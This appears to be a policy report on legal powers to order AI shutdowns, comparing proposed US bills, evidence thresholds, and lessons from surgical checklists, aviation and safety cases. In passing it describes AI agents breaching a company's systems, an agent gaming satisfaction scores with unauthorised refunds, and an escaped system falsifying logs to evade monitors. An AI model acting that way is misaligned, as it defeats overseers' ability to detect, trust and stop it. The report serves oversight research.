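Staff should record which method a shutdown drill tested. If they type "stop" and every agent stops, the drill shows that those agents accepted an instruction that day, but not whether staff could have stopped an agent that ignored it. A developer that counts this result as evidence of shutdown capability is assuming that the model's confidence is justified and that its training will carry over to a real emergency.

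Acceptance of shutdown matters most for copies that the developer can't reach, because the weights encode it and it is copied along with them. A stolen copy might still stop when told to, but whoever holds the weights can train it further and may be able to remove that tendency.

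## Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

A legal power to order a shutdown matters most when a company could stop its model but would rather not. Stopping a popular model costs the company money straight away, while most of the harm from leaving it running may fall on other people. Colgan and colleagues list commercial or legal concerns among the reasons a developer might fail to act.

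Congress has not passed a law designed for shutdown orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead, citing national security, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Two House bills from July would each create a dedicated shutdown power, but they differ on who could use it, when, and for how long.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act

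Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the power as covering systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". The Act's text is narrower because it requires an incident to have already occurred.

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce act earlier, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,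 or evading control.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of its cybersecurity agency | Secretary of Commerce |
| What it can stop | Inference, user access, particular accounts, the technology itself | All or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use |
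| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Appeal to the department | Within 48 hours; answer due within five days | Request a hearing within 10 days; decision due within 30 |
| Appeal to a court | Within 60 days | Only once the order is final, except on constitutional grounds |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day per violation; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
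| Check on compliance | The company confirms, and the department must verify | No duty to verify; the Attorney General can sue |

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, so the deadlines and penalties could change. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill still gives the government power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the revised bill.

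The Kill Switch Act's trigger comes later but requires much less harm. Any pursuit of an unintended goal can count as a loss of control, however little damage it does. A customer-service agent that gave unauthorised refunds to improve its satisfaction scores might qualify. The main safeguard is that the order must be proportionate to the incident, so an official would struggle to justify shutting down the whole model over some refunds.

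The FRONTIER Act has a higher threshold, but its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't exclude testing, and an order can cover internal use. It could therefore apply to tests that the Kill Switch Act probably excludes, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach. The Secretary would still have to find a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The breach apparently caused no harm on that scale, but an official could argue that agents able to break into one company might do far worse at another.

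The two bills also protect companies in different ways. Suppose a company receives a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on March 1. It has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, but also chooses the hearing officer. The order lapses by April 15 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. Until then, no court can suspend it unless the company argues that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional.

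Under the Kill Switch Act, the company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington during those first weeks. But the order has no end date, and if the department doesn't answer the company's petition within five days, the petition counts as refused. The FRONTIER Act is clearer about how an order ends. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the risk. The Secretary has 14 days to decide on a request to lift it.

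The FRONTIER Act order must also include a timeline for compliance, so the Secretary could demand that a model stop within ten minutes. But section 8 doesn't require developers to maintain the capability to do so. The Kill Switch Act requires the capability but doesn't specify how quickly a shutdown must happen. Congress could combine the two, but it would have to fix a conflict first. Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly refers to it, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't.

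### Proposals with fewer settled details

The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would also let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts. Hashim and colleagues report that this power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials hesitate, a model that needs approval stays unreleased, whereas under an emergency power it keeps running until someone signs an order.

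Senator John Kennedy planned a separate kill switch bill in September. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered three AI bills, none of which had a timetable for a vote at the time.

California's November recommendations would let state officials order an emergency shutdown. No one has introduced a bill yet, so legislators still have to decide what would trigger an order, who could issue it, how long it would last, how to appeal it, what the penalty for violating it would be, and how to check compliance. They also have to decide whether the power would apply mainly to models already in use or to new releases. The headline of the CalMatters story on LAist describes a switch to halt dangerous releases. The evidence for stopping a release would probably be test results, while the evidence for shutting down a running model might be an incident.

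In Britain, campaigners for a shutdown power backed an amendment on data centres, but the government rejected it. In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) quotes the objection that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States. An order to British data centres could shut down copies of an American model running there, but not copies abroad that British users reach over the internet.

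### How sure does an official need to be?

Officials will probably act too late if they wait for certainty, and will often shut down harmless systems if they react to every alarm. A calculation with invented numbers shows how to weigh the two mistakes.

Suppose a shutdown costs $0.6 billion in lost service. If the system really is dangerous, the shutdown prevents $20 billion of harm. Ordering it pays, on average, when:

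> chance of real danger × $20 billion > $0.6 billion

That is true whenever the chance is above 3 percent.

The official can't observe this chance directly and has to estimate it from an alarm, such as a report from a monitoring system. Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous. The alarm catches 90 percent of dangerous cases, but it also goes off in 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 cases:

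- 100 are dangerous, and the alarm goes off in 90 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the alarm goes off in 999 of them.

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8 percent, are real. That is well above the break-even point of 3 percent, so the official should order a shutdown each time, even though about 11 orders in 12 will stop a harmless system. Twelve shutdowns cost $7.2 billion and prevent about $20 billion of harm.

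An official who followed this policy correctly would look wrong most of the time. There is a 42 percent chance that the first ten shutdown orders would all be false alarms, and the official might lose the job or the authority to order shutdowns before issuing another.

The policy also depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row, which adjusts the row above it.

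| Assumption | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance needed to justify the order | Order the shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 8.3% | 3% | Yes |
| Only one case in 10,000 is dangerous | 0.9% | 3% | No |
| The alarm goes off in 5% of harmless cases | 1.8% | 3% | No |
| The shutdown prevents only 30% of the harm | 8.3% | 10% | No |
| Hospitals and a power grid rely on the model, so stopping it costs $3 billion | 8.3% | 15% | No |
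| The same, but hospitals and the grid keep access; stopping the rest costs $0.8 billion and prevents $18 billion of harm | 8.3% | 4.4% | Yes |

If a shutdown prevents only part of the harm, perhaps because copies are running elsewhere, the official needs stronger evidence before ordering it. A company that neglects its ability to carry out a shutdown therefore weakens the case for ordering one.

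The last two rows show why partial orders matter. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary limit a restriction to particular people or purposes, so an order could exempt hospitals. The exemption might be unnecessary if the hospitals already had a tested fallback. But it is dangerous if the harmful activity is coming through the exempt connection, and an official may not know that in the first hour.

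The same comparison can be made in lives, since dollar figures are a crude way to count deaths in hospitals or during blackouts. If stopping the model would probably kill 30 patients and leaving a dangerous system running would kill 1,000 people, the threshold is again 3 percent.

Shorter shutdown orders need less evidence because they cost less. If the $0.6 billion is the cost of a 30-day shutdown, each day costs $20 million and a three-day shutdown costs $60 million. If three days were enough to establish whether the danger was real, the order would be worth its cost when the chance of real danger was above about 0.3 percent. A 45-day provisional order would cost $900 million at the same rate if it ran in full. This favours a short first order that officials can extend if the evidence supports it, although three days might be too few. OpenAI took ten days in July to find and shut down every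 version of the model behind the Hugging Face breach.

Neither House bill states how likely the danger has to be. The FRONTIER Act refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", and lawyers could dispute whether an 8 percent chance is material. If a hearing officer required the danger to be more likely than not, the order in the example would fail. That standard would suit a shutdown costing $10 billion, half of the harm it might prevent, but it is far too strict for one costing $0.6 billion.

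Another part of the FRONTIER Act comes closer to this kind of calculation. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both. A verifier that finds a model fails this test and poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. That would give the Secretary evidence from someone other than the developer, but three days is a long time to wait if the model is already breaking into other companies' systems.

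The Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rule. The emergency clause in the House text requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident, so an official could comply without asking which hospitals would lose service. Requiring officials to consider the harm a shutdown would cause would be an easy improvement to that clause.

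### Why not leave the decision to the company?

The company often knows more than the government about its model and could act sooner, but it has different incentives. Suppose it would bear the whole $0.6 billion cost of a shutdown and expects to pay for only $2 billion of the $20 billion in harm. A shutdown is then worth the cost to the company only if the chance of danger is above 30 percent. At 8 percent, it would leave the model running, even if its managers were honest and had calculated the odds correctly.

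Supporters of regulation also doubt that companies will share what they know. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition letter to the Senate complaining that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The letter asks for binding standards and independent audits, not shutdown orders, but the complaint also applies to shutdown orders because officials can't issue one if nobody tells them there is a problem.

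Officials have biases too. An official who expects blame for a disaster, but not for lost business, might order too many shutdowns, while one who fears causing a blackout might order too few. Giving the government this power makes sense only if the law also limits its use.

### The case against an order power

An official who can switch off a company's main product has a lot of leverage over that company. A government could use that leverage to punish a critic or help a competitor, and a shutdown lasting a few weeks could do serious damage even if a court later found it unlawful. The FRONTIER Act's limits on courts increase the risk of such abuse during the provisional period. The Secretary must send Congress a copy of each order within three days, but has to publish only the final ones.

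Supporters can answer that the government already restricts models, with fewer safeguards. By October 2026 the Trump administration had an unpublished framework for model releases, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Section 8 would at least require written reasons and a way to end the order. It would also bind the President, and a developer could sue over a restriction that bypassed it. But an official could avoid section 8 by citing a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk.

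Limits on officials can also go too far. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model than it is under current law.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The July bills specify who could order a shutdown, though they differ. The criticism still seems fair about when an order would be justified. "Impending" could mean tomorrow or next year, and a model pursuing an unintended goal could be anything from a nuisance to an emergency. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by adding worked examples, including some that don't justify an order. It may feel pressure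 to move quickly, since half of US adults wanted a pause in AI development in a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier.

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner that a kill switch would cause a disaster instead of stopping one. For example, an attacker could trigger the shutdown of a model that hospitals and power companies use. Under both House bills, officials would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so the government would not have a switch of its own. An attacker would have to forge an order or break into the company's shutdown tool. Staff can guard against forgery by calling the department back on a known number. The tool is a more serious worry, because an attacker would need to steal only one tool to quickly stop every copy of the model.

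An attacker could also provoke a genuine order by faking evidence of danger. If such fakes raised the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm from 1 to 5 percent, officials in the earlier example would do better to ignore every alarm, including real ones. They would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as network records from a company that isn't involved.

The objection about models abroad is partly right. A shutdown order would do little about a Chinese developer's model, or about published weights on a stranger's computer. But an order to an American developer would cover its service to foreign customers, since the FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment includes foreign commerce. It would also apply by default to modified versions of the model. American companies ran the agents in the Hugging Face breach and the June models, and an order could have reached both companies. The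 power is still useful as long as officials remember that it covers only some of the most capable systems.

### Why officials can't simply cut the power

When a person misuses a model or a product malfunctions, the owner can usually obey a shutdown order. If an AI system has escaped its operator's control, the owner may be unable to stop it, and officials might want to cut off its electricity instead. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could legally do this quickly.

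The July bills would not change that. A Kill Switch Act order would apply only to the company covered by the Act. A FRONTIER Act order would apply to the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and to anyone who knows about the order and takes part with them in the restricted activity. That last group might include a cloud provider that keeps hosting the model. It is much less clear that it would include an electricity company supplying a building with dozens of tenants, and the company's lawyers would probably want a judge to decide whether the order applies.

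If private companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. The government would have to identify the building, find someone to name in the order and persuade a judge that the danger justified disconnecting other tenants. Forcing internet carriers to disconnect a site would be similarly difficult, because the legal powers for doing so are "ill-suited, untested, or both". If the agent moved to machines outside the United States in the meantime, an American order might no longer help.

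People may also fail to agree quickly enough that an AI system has escaped control, and a capable system could encourage the disagreement by falsifying its logs. Suppose it hid so well that the alarm in the earlier example caught only 20 percent of dangerous cases instead of 90. Even when the alarm went off, the chance of real danger would be about 2 percent, too low to justify a shutdown order.

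Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Legislators could settle some of this in advance by naming a court to hear urgent requests at any hour, stating what evidence it needs, and requiring data centre operators to be able to disconnect one tenant's machines, including from backup power. A judge could then order the operator to switch off a single rack without involving the electricity company or the other tenants.

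## What have checklists changed in medicine, aviation and industry?

For most companies, a shutdown law would amount to a list of things to have ready, such as an inventory of running copies, a named manager and a written procedure. Hospitals, airlines and the operators of dangerous plants have used similar lists for decades. The best evidence on whether lists work comes from surgery, where researchers can count deaths and complications before and after a hospital adopts a checklist. The two best-known studies of surgical checklists had very different results, although the lists were much the same.

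### Eight hospitals and a 19-item list

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara in rural Tanzania. The surgical team goes through 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, just before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm who the patient is and where they are about to cut, introduce themselves by name and role, check that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, and later count the needles and sponges.

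Each hospital collected data on several hundred patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then collected data on several hundred more. Along with the checklist, every hospital had a local leader and the support of its management, and the researchers told each one where its care had fallen short.

| | Before (3,733 patients) | After (3,955 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Any major complication | 11.0% | 7.0% |
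| Death | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Infection at the site of the operation | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Staff took all six safety steps that the researchers tracked | 34.2% | 56.7% |

After the hospitals adopted the checklist, deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third. But the study compared each hospital only with its own earlier results, so something other than the checklist could have caused the improvement. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit the effect of long-term trends. They also considered the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is watching. The improvement remained after they adjusted for whether an observer was in the operating room, but staff still knew that their hospital was taking part in a study.

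The figures for individual hospitals give some support to both explanations. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Earlier trials had shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent infections, so the list probably accounts for much of the drop. At another, staff took all six steps for 94.1 percent of patients before the list arrived and 94.2 percent afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent, so the six steps can't explain the improvement. Team briefings might, since none of the eight hospitals had a policy of holding them before, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams held them. Staff may also have taken extra care during the study.

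### 101 hospitals in Ontario

One of the eight hospitals was Toronto General, in Ontario, Canada. In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues measured the effect of adopting a checklist by using the province's health records to compare the three months before and after adoption at each of 101 hospitals. According to a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, the study covered 109,341 patients before adoption and 106,360 after, about 28 times as many in total as the eight-hospital study.

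The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

One explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. By their own count, Ontario's hospitals used the list in more than 90 percent of operations. In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the study, Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued that the list had probably failed because teams weren't really using it.

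Hospitals in Colorado reported that the surgical safety checklist was standard practice. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) had trained observers watch 854 operations at ten hospitals and found that compliance fell short (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, most staff said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that people marked it as complete when it wasn't.

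But box-ticking probably can't explain the whole gap. Haynes and colleagues saw complications fall by about 31 percent at the four hospitals in high-income countries. Suppose teams get that benefit whenever they use the list properly, and none when they only tick the boxes. The odds of a complication in Ontario fell by 3 percent, which would mean that teams used the list properly in only about one operation in ten. Statistical uncertainty allows for a fall of up to 10 percent, which would mean about one operation in three. Box-ticking on that scale is possible, but it seems likely that the eight-hospital study also overstated the benefit, or that Ontario's hospitals were already taking many of the steps.

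Ontario's result doesn't rule out a useful effect on deaths. The uncertainty runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase, and a reduction near 20 percent would be well worth having from a list that costs so little.

### Trials and reviews since

A randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals came closer to isolating the checklist's effect. Surgical specialties adopted it one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare those using it with those that hadn't started. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, and patients went home almost a day earlier on average. Deaths also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

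In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, Haugen (2019) examined whether the benefit in that trial depended on how well teams used the list. Infections fell by about half where teams completed all three parts. This fits Leape's explanation, although teams that complete every part may also be more careful in other ways.

Reviews of the wider research haven't settled the question. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies with mixed results. In one American study of 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent, but deaths and the overall infection rate barely changed. That study reported nine outcomes, so even if the checklist did nothing, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one statistically significant result, assuming the outcomes were independent.

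In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All three linked the surgical checklist to fewer complications and deaths, but most of the underlying studies were observational, and González Mariño rated overall confidence in the results "critically low". Surgical deaths in Scotland fell by 36.6 percent in relative terms around the time of its national checklist programme, though other changes could have contributed to the fall.

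Most of these studies also report little about how teams used the list. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) found little research describing how teams complete it, more than a decade after hospitals began using it. The list probably reduces complications where teams use it fully, but requiring hospitals to use it while letting them report on themselves had little measurable effect.

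### Why pilots read the list before takeoff

Surgeons took the idea of checklists from aviation. *Checklists as a central part of surgical safety culture* (2022) links the idea to the analysis of a series of air accidents in the 1970s, but pilots' checklists go back to the 1930s. In October 1935, a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in Ohio because the crew had taken off with the flight controls locked. Pilots responded by writing short lists of steps to check before takeoff and landing.

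On a typical airliner, one pilot reads an item aloud, and the other looks at the switch or gauge and calls out its position. If the flaps (the panels that give the wings extra lift at low speed) aren't set for takeoff, the pilots can still set them. The pilot answering doesn't have to rely on memory, and a colleague hears the reply. The list usually produces no paperwork. A form that someone fills in afterwards mainly serves people elsewhere, and it comes too late to help the pilots correct the flaps before takeoff.

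Surgical teams can use the same checklist as a group check or as paperwork. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes British staff reading the checks aloud to the whole team. At a hospital in a low-income country, which the study calls Mbile, one nurse ticked the boxes based on what he or she thought had happened, or quietly asked individuals whether they had remembered a task. Either practice could produce a completed form. Even in Britain, staff often kept doing other work during what was supposed to be a moment of silence.

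Two American accidents show the limits of cockpit checklists. In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet took off from Detroit without its flaps set and crashed, killing 156 people. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew had not gone through the checklist that covered the flaps. An alarm should have warned them, but it had no electrical power. A year later, a Delta crew in Dallas did read its checklist. When the flight engineer called out the flaps, the first officer gave the usual reply for flaps in the correct position, although they weren't extended. The plane crashed, killing 14 people.

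A crew that reads the same list several times a day can learn the answers by heart. Reading the list aloud, even at the right moment, helps only if someone looks at the flaps, so airliners also have an alarm that doesn't depend on the list.

### The Nimrod safety case

Some systems are too complicated to cover with a checklist that people can read aloud in a minute. For these, Britain's military and its nuclear and rail industries use safety cases. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For an aircraft, one claim might be that leaking fuel can't catch fire. The argument might be that fuel can't reach anything hot, and the evidence would include drawings, inspections and tests.

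*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the adoption of this approach to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Asking operators to argue that their own plant is safe should make them look for hazards that a general rulebook would miss.

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and touched a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

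The Nimrod had a safety case. It took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It even listed the fire hazard from the hot pipe, as number H73. The inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how three organisations handled the list:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had the job of assessing each hazard. It left 40 percent of them "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At the handover it gave the impression that the work was finished.
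- The Ministry of Defence's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. It later marked H73 as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of the reports.

The three checks weren't independent, because each organisation trusted that another had done the work properly. Everyone also assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A fourth signature would probably have changed nothing. Industrial shutdown systems have a similar problem when their backup switches share a part.

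Haddon-Cave (2017) also told the nuclear industry, in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. They were the people most likely to have seen fuel leaks.

He still considers safety cases invaluable. He wants organisations to keep them short and write them in-house with front-line staff. He would also rename them "risk cases", so that writers look for ways the system could be dangerous instead of collecting reasons to call it safe. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

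### How compliance separates from safety

A safety document can be useless even when nobody lies. There was some misleading conduct in the Nimrod case, but most people involved sincerely thought the aircraft was safe. Researchers have described several ways in which honest organisations can comply with safety requirements without reducing the risk.

A vague law lets organisations decide what compliance looks like. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. They set up equal-opportunity offices, policies and complaint procedures, which showed that they took the law seriously, whether or not they hired and promoted people more fairly. Edelman calls this symbolic compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she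 and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance without examining how well they worked. If a law required a "shutdown capability" without defining it, courts could similarly come to accept whatever policies AI companies had written.

Such structures sometimes work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly's *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) compared the results of different diversity measures at 708 American workplaces. Employers could have ticked a box for any of these measures, but diversity training did little to bring more women and Black Americans into management, while making particular people responsible for progress did the most.

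Auditors can add to the problem by checking what is easy to check. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that because auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, they inspect its internal controls. Those controls have to leave records, so staff put effort into producing the records. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to look at the process instead of the substance. He also cited a former railway inspector, who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that audits tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. The inspector said auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

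Drew Rae and David Provan's *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019) examines how people in safety jobs spend their time. Some of their work changes the equipment or the way people do a task, which can prevent an accident. Much of it, including reports, audits and meetings, shows managers, regulators and customers that the organisation cares about safety. A company may lose its licence or its customers without some of this work, but people can mistake finishing a report for making something safer. The Nimrod team spent four years on a safety case and left the hot pipe in place. In November 2004 a similar duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the inquiry thought should have been treated as a warning.

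### When rules about process reduce harm

Regulators can't always respond to these failures by dropping rules about process and regulating results instead, as Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can prescribe equipment, set a result that companies must achieve, or require each company to identify its own hazards, plan how to control them, and follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer call the third approach management-based regulation. They think it makes most sense when companies are too different for one technical rule to suit them all, and when results are hard to measure.

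Food safety is hard to regulate by results because testing a sausage for bacteria destroys it, so a factory can't test them all. Hazards also differ between a sausage factory and a juice plant. Shutdown is easier to regulate by results because an inspector can time a drill. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, a law should set a time limit for shutdown and require planning only for problems that a drill can't measure, such as finding copies of the system that nobody knew about.

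In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear tested whether planning rules reduce harm. Fourteen American states had adopted laws that made factories plan how to prevent pollution. The factories generally didn't have to carry out their plans, but factories under these laws cut their releases of toxic chemicals by about 30 percent more than similar factories elsewhere. The effect lasted about six years. Perhaps factories found all the cheap improvements in their first plans, or perhaps planning became routine. Factories also reported their own releases, so part of the drop could be a change in reporting.

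The offshore oil industry provides some evidence for safety cases. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, cites an estimate by the risk consultancy Det Norske Veritas that the accidents prevented by safety cases in the North Sea would have cost more than twice as much as the safety cases did. The estimate compares later accidents with those expected from the industry's past record, so it may include the effects of other improvements made after Piper Alpha. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, uses North Sea data to answer the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's critique of safety cases, and thinks the critique puts too much weight on the Nimrod.

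Safety cases are widely used, but the evidence for them is thin. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases*, point out that supporters have mostly justified them with theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. They would like researchers to establish what safety cases are supposed to achieve, how they achieve it, and how to measure whether they succeed.

Management-based rules also need inspectors who compare the plan with the workplace. In the London Review of Books essay, Hugh Pennington, a microbiologist who led the inquiry into an E. coli outbreak in South Wales, compares the Nimrod with the butcher in that case. The butcher had a written food-safety plan, as the law required, but the plan was untrue and the inspectors failed to catch it.

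### Conditions for a list to work

Nobody has tested the following conditions as a set, and the successful cases differ from the failures in several ways at once. But each condition has some support from the cases above, and an outsider could check whether it holds in another field.

| Condition | Where it mattered | How to check it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Each item calls for an action that reduces the harm | Antibiotics before surgery prevent infections | Ask for the evidence behind each item |
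| People use the list while they can still act on the answer | Pilots can set the flaps before takeoff | Compare the time of each entry with the time of the step it protects |
| The people doing the work take part | Few Nimrod crew members knew of their safety case | Ask front-line staff what the list covers |
| An unresolved item stops the work | The Nimrod flew with H73 unresolved | Find the open items and see whether work went ahead anyway |
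| Someone checks the equipment or the work itself | The Delta crew gave the right answer about the wrong flap setting | Watch a random sample and compare it with the organisation's own figures |
| The list comes with training and a local leader | The eight hospitals had both | Ask who leads the work and how many hours of training staff get |
| Someone measures the harm separately | Ontario's health records showed little change despite high reported use | Compare harm before and after, using data from someone other than the list's users |

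A checklist's length also matters, though none of these studies tested it separately. The Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* advises that checklists be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world", and the Nimrod's safety case met none of these criteria.

An outsider with little time could start by asking how often people using the list have stopped to fix something. Suppose a company has completed its list 500 times and never found a problem. If one case in 100 had a problem and the checks caught them all, the chance of finding none would be less than 1 percent. Either the company's work is unusually good or its staff aren't really checking. The outsider could find out which by planting a harmless fault before the next check and seeing whether anyone reports it.

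## Have written safety requirements changed how AI is built and deployed?

AI developers have been writing safety requirements for themselves since 2023, and states began turning some of them into law in 2025. These requirements have led companies to produce many documents, do a good deal of testing, and build some safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model, and later limited its release, citing its own written rules, but it is hard to show that the company would have acted differently without them.

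The evidence on written AI safety requirements mostly comes from comparing what a document required with what a company did, and asking what else could explain the company's behaviour. This is weaker than the evidence on surgical checklists, because nobody can measure the requirements' effect on AI catastrophes the way researchers measured the checklists' effect on deaths.

### What companies published

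METR, a nonprofit evaluator, proposed in 2023 that AI developers publish safety frameworks, documents stating which risks they test for and what they will do at set thresholds. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks by December 2025, which left eight of the 20 signatories without one. The promise probably helped produce the nine new frameworks, though some companies may have been copying competitors or preparing for European rules.

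METR also compared what the twelve frameworks contain:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Measures to prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for the weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
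| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company explains how it might change its framework, but a third don't say when they would halt development. METR also counts generously, including elements whether or not they are binding. It credits Elon Musk's company xAI with capability thresholds, for example, although xAI's framework describes them as ones the company "may utilize". None of the nine elements covers how to stop a model that is already running, so a company could include all nine and still have no tested shutdown procedure.

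*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the same twelve documents more strictly, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies also made commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text, and gave a company a point for each indicator that public documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was a little over 50 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on securing their weights.

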